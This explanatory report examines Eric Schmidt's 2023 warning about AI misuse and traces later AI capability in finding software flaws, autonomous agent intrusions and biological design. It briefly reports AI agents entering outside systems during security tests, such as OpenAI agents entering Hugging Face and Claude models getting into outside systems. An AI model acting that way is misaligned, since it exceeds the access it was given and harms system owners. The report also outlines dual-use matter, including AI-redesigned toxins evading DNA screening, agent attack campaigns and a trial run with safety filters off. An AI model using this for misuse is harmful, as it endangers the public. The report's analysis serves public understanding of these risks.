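# Eric Schmidt's 2023 warning that AI could harm or kill many people

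## What Schmidt said in London in May 2023, and how it was reported

On 24 May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London that artificial intelligence (AI) posed an "existential risk", by which he meant that it could harm or kill very many people. He said that AI systems might find unrepaired flaws in software or discover "new kinds of biology", and that "evil people" might then misuse these discoveries. News outlets from Australia to the United States reported the warning within days.

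Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then became its executive chairman. From 2018 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the US government. The commission's final report ran to 756 pages and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Eric Schmidt*, urged the country to defend itself against malicious uses of AI. Schmidt had therefore been concerned about misuse for some time, but he had been less worried about the machines themselves. Roberts (2016), in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, reported that he dismissed as nonsense the film plots in which computers enslave humanity.

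Warnings about AI from technology executives were not unusual by May 2023. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was six months old. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and Elon Musk and more than a thousand others had signed it. Schmidt opposed the pause because, he told the Australian Financial Review, it would "simply benefit China"; Prakash (2023) reported his position in April in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for licensing and a new agency to regulate AI. Six days after Schmidt's talk, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's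 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

### The remarks

No transcript from the Journal is readily available, so this section relies on reporters who quoted Schmidt, whose versions mostly agree. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) published one of the fullest sets of quotations.

Schmidt said his concern was "actually existential", and that "existential risk is defined as many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He gave no number. He said the scenarios he had in mind were "not today but reasonably soon". Eight days earlier, on CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023), he had been slightly more specific about timing, saying that "the really bad things" would happen "in the next few years", though there he was talking mainly about misinformation.

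The first route was that AI systems would "find zero-day exploits in cyber issues". A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who maintain the software, so called because they have had zero days to fix it. A zero-day exploit is a working method of attack that uses such a flaw. Schmidt's phrase conflates the two, since an attacker finds the vulnerability and then has to build the exploit. The distinction matters because finding a flaw can also help maintainers fix it, whereas a finished exploit is mostly useful to an attacker. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people* called zero-day exploits "gaps in cybersecurity that hackers could abuse", which is too broad because it would also cover a weak password. DailyAI's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2023) came closer by describing them as flaws that developers do not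 know about, though that defines the vulnerability rather than the exploit.

None of these reports quotes Schmidt explaining how a software flaw would lead to deaths. An attacker might use the flaw to shut down hospitals, or a power grid in winter, but each step in such a scenario is a further assumption, and the number of people killed depends on all of them.

"New kinds of biology" is even vaguer. On its own, the phrase could describe drug research, and on CNN Schmidt had praised AI's contribution to biology and drug discovery as "all good". The Daily Mail, in a report that the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News reposted, took the phrase to mean a route to "fearsome new bioweapons", but its reporter also noted that Schmidt had not gone into detail. The word "bioweapons" is the newspaper's, though the interpretation is probably right, since Schmidt mentioned evil people immediately afterwards.

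Schmidt then said of both routes, "Now, this is fiction today, but its reasoning is likely to be true", and added that "we" should be ready to prevent misuse when the fiction became real. He seems to have meant that nobody could yet do these things with AI, but that it was reasonable to infer from the technology's progress that they would become possible. The danger he described came from people using AI. He did not suggest in the quoted remarks that an AI system might attack anyone on its own initiative, so the warning did not contradict what he had said about film plots in 2016. He had considered that possibility too. When CNN's host asked him whether AI might one day act on desires of its own, he answered that future systems would be capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that they would make themselves steadily more intelligent. He said this would bring "a different regulatory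 set of problems", and that the present ones should come first.

Schmidt did not claim to know what to do. He called how to regulate AI "a broader question for society" and thought the United States was unlikely to set up a new regulator for it.

Part of his pessimism came from a comparison with nuclear weapons. "Nuclear had the property that there was a scarcity, which was enriched uranium", Schmidt said, and "We are alive today because it was really hard to get that." Weapons typically take uranium enriched to more than 90%, which demands advanced technical skill, according to The Asia Business Daily. Even a group that knows how a bomb works needs this material, so its scarcity kept the number of nuclear powers small. Schmidt saw no such scarcity in AI. A trained model is a large file that can be copied without using up any material. Schmidt pointed out that a thief could carry the technology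 away on a hard drive or a USB stick, according to the same newspaper, which draws on the British Daily Telegraph.

Schmidt had also used the uranium comparison on CNN, again referring to "evil people", but there he said it was misinformation that lacked a bottleneck, because "a new Osama bin Laden" could put out as much of it as he liked. The host had just suggested that society already had limits on stolen nuclear codes and novel viruses but none on social media, and Schmidt called that "extremely well put". Eight days later, in London, he named new biology as one of his two dangers. It would be unfair to make much of a courtesy to an interviewer. But the uranium comparison looks like a general argument about how easily AI spreads, which he could apply to whichever harm was under discussion, and it is not evidence of how likely either of the London scenarios was.

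In the same session, Schmidt was optimistic about jobs. Goldman Sachs had estimated in March that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million jobs in the United States and Europe, but Schmidt argued that people have had too few children for so long that a smaller young generation will have to look after a large old one, leaving "too many jobs and not enough people for at least the next 30 years". Bove (2023), in *Society’s refusal to have enough babies is what will save it*, also quotes him predicting "lots of job conflagration", with some jobs created and others lost. His argument works only if AI displaces fewer workers than ageing removes, and the reports give no estimate from him of either number.

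### Two meanings of "existential risk"

Schmidt said that existential risk "is defined as" mass harm, but the standard academic definition is much narrower. In a 2002 paper that brought the term into academic use, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), described existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require a permanent loss, so the number of deaths matters only because enough deaths could make the loss permanent.

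A catastrophe that killed one million of the world's eight billion people, or one person in 8,000, would clearly meet Schmidt's definition. It would not meet Bostrom's or Ord's, because the remaining 7.999 billion people could recover. Even an event that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, and on the academic definitions it would be existential only if they and their descendants could never rebuild. Conversely, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might meet Bostrom's and Ord's definitions while killing comparatively few people, but it would meet Schmidt's only on a broad reading of "harmed".

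Schmidt's claim could therefore come true with much less harm than the word "existential" suggests, which also makes it more plausible. Two days before the London session, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had published a post that also used the phrase "existential risk", but it was about superintelligence, AI systems that would exceed expert skill in most fields. Less than a week after Schmidt spoke, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that was explicitly about extinction. Because the three warnings came so close together, anyone following the news could have taken them for one. Schmidt's definition, however, would already cover a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, the two dangers that the statement listed alongside extinction from AI.

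### How the press carried it

Many of the reports rely on one account by the broadcaster CNBC. Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) credits CNBC, and The Daily Wire's opinion column *Maybe We Really Should Be Scared To Death Of Artificial Intelligence* takes its Schmidt quotations from the same account. Science Times (2023) drew on MailOnline, Business Insider and CNBC, and in its version "many, many, many, many people" became "several people". The number of articles is therefore weak evidence that many reporters heard him.

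Editors mostly cut Schmidt's qualifications first, namely "not today" and "fiction today". Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) left "not today" out of its headline, which described a risk that "could kill or harm 'many, many people'". The article quoted "not today but reasonably soon" but stopped just before "fiction today". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Former Google CEO Calls AI An ‘Existential Risk’* omitted both phrases and didn't mention software flaws or biology, so its readers weren't told how or when AI might kill many people. The Washington Examiner, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the British technology site Verdict printed both phrases in their stories.

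| Report | Times "many" appears in the definition | "Not today" in the article | "Fiction today" in the article | Day given for the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | three | yes | yes | "last week" |
| Business Insider | four | yes | no | none |
| Washington Examiner | four | yes | yes | Tuesday |
| NDTV | four | yes | yes | Wednesday |
| Verdict | four | yes | yes | Wednesday |
| Android Authority | four | yes | yes | Wednesday |
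| DailyAI | four | yes | no | none |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | four | no | no | Wednesday |

The small differences in wording do not change the meaning. ACS and NDTV have "the reasoning is likely to be true" where the Washington Examiner, Verdict and Android Authority have "its reasoning", which suggests that more than one person wrote down his words. The Washington Examiner almost certainly has the date wrong, because 24 May was a Wednesday and Bove, whose article appeared that afternoon, also gives Wednesday.

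Android Authority reported that Schmidt was worried about "massive job losses", the reverse of what he had argued. Bove's article for Fortune led with birth rates, with a headline about how a shortage of babies would save society from "the existential threat of A.I.", which meant unemployment. The article did not quote the "harmed or killed" warning, so someone who read only Fortune that day would have thought Schmidt was an optimist.

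### Whether he called for regulation

NDTV wrote that Schmidt had "called for regulations on AI", and other outlets implied the same. Business Insider reported him as saying that governments needed to prevent misuse. His quoted words are weaker than these accounts, because he said he wanted "us" to be ready to know how to prevent misuse but did not say who should prevent it or how.

Ten days earlier, in an interview broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May, Schmidt had objected to "premature regulation" because governments always write it "in a restrictive way". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner) reports that he preferred "an agreement among the key players" not to race to the bottom, together with international agreement on which behaviours were the worst. He said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and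 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* (Al-Sibai) replied that companies which write their own rules have a conflict of interest. The day before the London session, *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (Moon, 2023) contrasted his view with those of Altman, who wanted an international inspectorate like the one for atomic energy, and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, who wanted governments to draw up policy.

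Schmidt did support some regulation. Between the two events, he said on CNN that government should be "a bit more aggressive" about AI-generated falsehoods on social media. He also wanted platforms to know who their users were and to carry some liability for what they recommend. He was more willing to regulate the uses of AI that he thought he understood than the development of the models. That leaves a gap in the London warning, because if the danger is a malicious outsider who copies a model onto a USB stick, an agreement among the leading companies would not bind that person. Such an agreement could still help if the companies committed to guarding their models well, but Schmidt does not make that argument in any of the reports.

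### The charge of hyperbole

Brian Mullins, chief executive of the AI company Mind Foundry, responded to the warning in Verdict. He complained of "the level of hyperbole that is leading to irrational and unproductive discourse", which he said would not solve real-world problems, and asked for action based on "rational judgement and understanding".

Schmidt's own qualifications answer a fair part of Mullins's complaint. Schmidt had called the scenarios fiction, placed them in the future and blamed human misuse for the danger, which was more restrained than the headlines. Mullins was also talking about "the current conversation around AI" as a whole. He has a point about the word "existential", because Schmidt could have used a plainer word if he meant a disaster that most of humanity would survive. Mullins is also right that Schmidt offered no solution. His complaint is weaker against the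 scenarios themselves, because Schmidt had named a testable ability, finding unknown flaws in software, and AI systems have since acquired it.

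## AI and unknown software flaws, 2023 to 2026

When Schmidt spoke in May 2023, GPT-4 was the best public AI model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published that March, reported that the model could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough to fit into its input, but expert testers found that it performed poorly at building exploits for them. Schmidt's phrase "fiction today" was therefore about right. By September 2026, AI agents had found an unknown flaw in a medical-imaging tool and used it to break into a university server, after one short instruction from the person running them.

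### How a model looks for a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use the model to find software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a weakness might be, runs the program to test the guess, and starts again if the guess was wrong. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw and how to reproduce it. The researchers also have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and they assign separate copies of the model to the most promising files. A final copy checks whether each reported flaw is real and important enough to merit attention.

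Most of the reliability comes from testing. A model that only read code could easily report flaws that don't exist, but a crash is hard to dispute, and software can confirm memory faults automatically. The same researchers sent the Firefox browser's developers 112 reports from the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws.

Finding a software flaw is only the first step toward harming people. Many flaws only make a program crash, and building an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw. An attacker with an exploit still has to reach a machine that runs the software, get past its other defences, and do something there that hurts people. A model can be excellent at finding flaws but contribute little to the later steps, so evidence that it can find flaws should not count as evidence that it can cause this harm.

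### From one flaw to thousands

Google Project Zero (2024) described the first unknown flaw that Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, found in real software, a bug in the widely used database engine SQLite. The researchers gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes the developers might have missed. The agent's first test failed because it needed an add-on missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent switched to a built-in feature, and a few steps later SQLite crashed. Google told the developers in early October 2024, and they fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

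Google claimed only the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. A group called Team Atlanta had found a less serious flaw in SQLite earlier that year, which is why Google chose the program. The researchers also tried to find their flaw again with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes, but the fuzzer had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well.

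Team Atlanta had made its discovery in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. The team won the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and 18 real ones.

The number of flaws found by AI then grew quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. The model was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. According to Carlini and colleagues, it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

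Two months later Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. The researchers also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each run could cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The researchers attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which suggests that other developers would also reach it without aiming for it.

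Schmidt warned about people misusing AI, so it matters how much skill and money misuse requires. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and uncovered several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

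Some of the findings were less alarming than others. An attacker could use the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine remotely, but the researchers do not describe a way to take it over. They say a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program many video services rely on, would be hard to turn into an exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that isolates a cloud provider's customers from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it.

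Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Outsiders could check few of them because, when Carlini and colleagues wrote, over 99% had not been fixed and their details had to stay secret. The researchers published cryptographic fingerprints of some secret reports so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic had them at the time. They also hired security professionals to review 198 reports, who agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This is decent evidence that the flaws were serious, though it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the model.

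Sceptics replied that smaller models find some of the same flaws when someone shows them where to look. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it isn't reassuring. Small models are cheap, and anyone can download and run some of them, so if they are nearly as good, restricting the best model protects less than it seems to. The comparison also leaves out most of the searching, because the small models were given the right few lines of code, whereas Mythos Preview started with the whole program. Finding a known flaw in a short extract also doesn't show that a small model could match the Firefox exploits.

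Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos Preview to a group of companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them start repairing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

### The first criminal uses

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 11 May, a month after that announcement. It describes a zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such exploit Google had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once.

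Google inferred that AI was used from the script's long, textbook-like explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. It had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit, and did not believe that the model was its own Gemini. The script's style is better evidence that a model wrote it than that a model found the flaw. But the type of flaw also fits Google's explanation. The developers had written an exception that contradicted their own security rule, and a fuzzer misses that kind of mistake because nothing crashes.

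The exploit worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. Google thought that its discovery of the plan might have prevented the attack, and it worked with the maintainers to disclose the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors in using the exploit probably also helped prevent the attack. It also calls this the first "confirmed" case, which is a stronger claim than Google's "we believe".

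In October 2026 a much bigger problem emerged in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Two critical flaws allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did. But the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said that an outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Work on that flaw stalled repeatedly because the developers could not agree on a fix and knew of no way to run code through it. Both flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after a review by AI companies. So for at least one of them, AI's contribution was probably to show how dangerous a known problem was.

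Details of the two PHP flaws leaked one day before the planned disclosure, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026), and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October while they installed the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. By then the maintainers had known about both flaws for weeks, so on a strict definition these were no longer zero-day vulnerabilities, but people running websites still had no fix to install.

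### The attack through MONAI Label

The fullest account of AI agents finding and using an unknown flaw comes from a server that the attacker left open to the internet without a password. Amazon's threat researchers came across it on 10 September 2026. The server was running Cairn, an open-source tool that coordinates several AI agents, and it held the operator's instructions and a history of the agents' actions. Amazon published its findings in November.

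The operator had supplied a list of internet addresses belonging to universities in East Asia and one goal, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to type commands on the target machine. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the agents planned and adjusted their approach without the operator choosing each step. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence because the instructions were in Simplified Chinese, the clock was set to Chinese time and the targets were likely to interest China. It did not name a group or establish that a government was involved.

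Most of the campaign, which began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one university's database server without getting in. At another target, they collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and research papers, then tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over six hours, none of which worked (Zorz, 2026, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*).

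The attackers' AI agents successfully attacked MONAI Label, a free program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The program did not properly check where it saved uploaded files, so an outsider could place files where they did not belong. The agents began writing files on the server about eleven minutes after they started examining the program. Some reports combine this with what happened later. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the attackers gained "root", meaning full control of a machine, within minutes, but they did so only in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

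The attack is confirmed to have gained full control of one university server. The operator later gave the agents a route into a second university's network, where the same program was running, and told them to attack other machines there. Greig reports the second break-in as fact, but The Hacker News notes that Amazon believed it happened the same way and had not confirmed it.

MONAI Label was also a fairly easy target. It does not require a login by default, and its documentation warns users not to expose it to the internet, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). The flaw was a familiar kind of mistake in handling file locations, far less subtle than the one in OpenBSD, and a skilled person could probably have found it too. The new part was that the agents kept going through a day of failures, chose their own methods, and needed almost nothing from the operator.

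Version 0.8.6, released on 22 November, fixes the flaw. Suriq recommends version 0.8.8, released three days later, because it repairs two more critical flaws. Reports disagree about whether a patch exists, mainly because they appeared on different days. The maintainers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October, so Greig was correct to write on 20 November that they had fixed the flaw. The Hacker News was also correct to point out a day later that users still had no fixed version to install. Version 0.8.6 came out 75 days after the campaign began, and for the last 34 of those days an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the fix in the public code.

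The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that on 23 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

According to Zorz, Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn. Google had seen it in break-ins at American aerospace companies, and attackers had used a similar tool, Artex, against banks in South Korea. These attacks support Schmidt's comparison with uranium better than any evidence available in 2023, because anyone can download and copy Cairn for free.

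In mid-2026, AI agents also broke into real systems during security tests without a malicious person directing them, a possibility Schmidt did not mention in London. OpenAI's agents entered the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had got into outside systems.

### How soon was "reasonably soon"?

Schmidt gave no date, so the best one can do is count the months from his talk.

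| Milestone | Date | Months after May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's agent finds an unknown flaw in SQLite | October 2024 | 17 |
| DARPA holds the final of its AI Cyber Challenge | August 2025 | 27 |
| Anthropic reports more than 500 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 33 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | April 2026 | 35 |
| Google reports a criminal zero-day exploit developed with AI | May 2026 | 36 |
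| AI agents find and use the flaw in MONAI Label | September 2026 | 40 |
| PHP's maintainers repair two critical flaws after a review by AI companies | October 2026 | 41 |

The discovery Schmidt predicted took 17 to 35 months, depending on whether one counts a single flaw or large numbers of working exploits. The misuse took about three years, which most people would call reasonably soon.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

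Both attackers and defenders can use AI to find software flaws, and defenders have done so at least as much. Google Cloud reported in July 2025 that Google's AI agent Big Sleep, together with intelligence about attackers' plans, had identified an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use, and that Google had stopped the attack. The company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack, though its account is the only evidence for this.

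Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, which also raised fears of helping attackers and are now a standard way of making software safer. In the short term, they think attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

The comparison is reasonable for finding flaws, but that no longer seems to be defenders' main difficulty. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could check and repair them, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its potential findings by April 2026. PHP's developers had known about one of their flaws since 2024. The agents took eleven minutes to start writing files through MONAI Label, but users waited more than ten weeks for a version that prevented this. Defenders do best when they find a flaw before the software ships, as with SQLite in 2024,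 because then nobody has to install a fix. For software already in use, AI will have to speed up repairs as well. Google already uses a system called CodeMender to write fixes automatically, but an administrator still has to install them.

It remains unclear how many people such attacks could kill. Cyberattacks can contribute to deaths even without AI. In June 2024 criminals disabled computers at Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, the NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital said the attack had caused a long delay in a patient's test result, which contributed to the patient's death. To harm people on the scale Schmidt described, an attacker would probably have to keep hospitals, power or water out of action in many places for a long time. Controlling one research server would not achieve that. A flaw in software as common as PHP could do more harm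 because it gives an attacker a way into many organisations at once, but the attacker would still need to reach systems that people's lives depend on and stop their operators from restoring them.

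## AI and new biology, 2023 to 2026

When Schmidt said that AI might "discover new kinds of biology", he could have meant at least three things. AI might find natural systems that no scientist has described. It might design molecules or organisms that have never existed. Or it might help people with little training make known pathogens. Many biosecurity researchers worry about this last possibility, which is close to what Schmidt later called the "Bin Laden scenario", though it isn't new biology. By December 2026, AI had flagged an unusual natural system and designed working viruses that infect bacteria. The evidence on whether it helps novices make pathogens was mixed.

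### Finding unknown natural systems

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system has an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene beside it, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

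*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's researchers asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around this type of enzyme. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it. After 21.5 hours, the agents had filed 19 reports for people to read. The important report came from an agent that was reading raw DNA near an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting.

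Nobody knows what the enzyme system does. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short RNAs, but have not shown that the enzyme is active. The human contribution was larger than the announcement suggests. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude worked under "only high-level direction", but the technical report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), says the human authors directed the analysis after the search.

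Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. He said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this but had shared unpublished work with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on that information. In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said Claude had been able to read parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages. Mestre said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his work, although the Turkish headline refers to a "stolen" discovery.

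Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. This is compatible with Mestre's account, since his team had published nothing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", so two groups could easily have found it independently. No public evidence establishes whether they did.

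A second objection is that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. One biologist argued this, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This objection matters more to Schmidt's warning than who made the discovery first, because an unexplained pattern in a bacterial virus harms nobody. To misuse it, someone would have to learn its function and then find a way to turn it against people, and both are slow laboratory work. AI has advanced faster with software flaws partly because biology rarely offers a test as quick as crashing a program.

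OpenAI treats scientific creativity as a possible source of danger. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI included it because such creativity "could be a gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research". In a second test, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics have not yet made public.

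### Designing new viruses and proteins

In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, reported the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. They used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text. Their template was a well-studied bacteriophage that has only 11 genes and cannot infect people. The researchers made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The team sees a medical use for the method because a mixture of the new viruses could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the original one.

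If Schmidt's warning was about design, his "fiction" became real in 28 months. But the virus was among the smallest and best understood, experts chose which designs to make, and 95% of those failed. Viruses that infect humans are mostly larger and interact with a far more complicated host. Evo's developers also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Because Evo's weights are public, the effectiveness of that precaution depends partly on what other people do with the models.

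General-purpose models have begun to run this kind of design work too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Designing one used to take specialists months. Claude operated the existing specialised design programs, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of its proteins bound their targets. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic supplied a prompt of about 16,000 words and up to 12,500 hours on advanced chips. A novice typing a question would supply far less, though a prompt is easy to copy once an expert has written it.

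AI had already designed toxic chemicals when Schmidt spoke in London. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in Japanese, reports that drug-discovery software run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The scientists made none of the molecules, and a list of them is still far from a weapon. They published the experiment in March 2022, fourteen months before his talk.

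### Screening DNA orders

Making a designed protein or virus usually requires ordering DNA from a company that synthesizes it. Many of these companies use software to screen each order against known dangerous sequences. AI threatens this check because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used open-source design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran the variants through four screening programs, which could not catch them reliably. The researchers called the gap a "zero-day", a term from computer security, which in a sense linked the two routes to harm that Schmidt had named, cyberattacks and new biology. They also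 followed the usual practice in computer security by telling the software's developers privately and helping them write fixes before publishing. After the updates, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work.

The whole study took place on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic, including those in the remaining 3%. Suppliers that don't screen their orders catch nothing, so the 97% doesn't measure overall safety.

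Later work suggests that this kind of task no longer needs an expert. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three digital tasks that combine biology with programming, one of which concerned DNA screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The researchers also checked one harmless task in a real laboratory, where a robot following a model's instructions assembled the intended DNA.

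### Help with known pathogens: the early studies

Researchers measure this kind of help as uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. Two studies appeared in January 2024. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams role-play planning a biological attack over seven weeks, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

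These results were reassuring about the models of 2023, but they covered only planning and knowledge, and the models soon improved. In April 2025, the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems of the kind virologists learn to solve through experience. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, scored 22% on average. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and did better than 94% of them.

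Even models that anyone can download now reach this level. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that an open-weight model Meta built for programming roughly matched the human experts on the questions that need no images, though it did no better than other open models. In November 2026 the developers of another model, Beam, placed it among the best on this part of the test, but cautioned in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

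### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on what novices can do with AI comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

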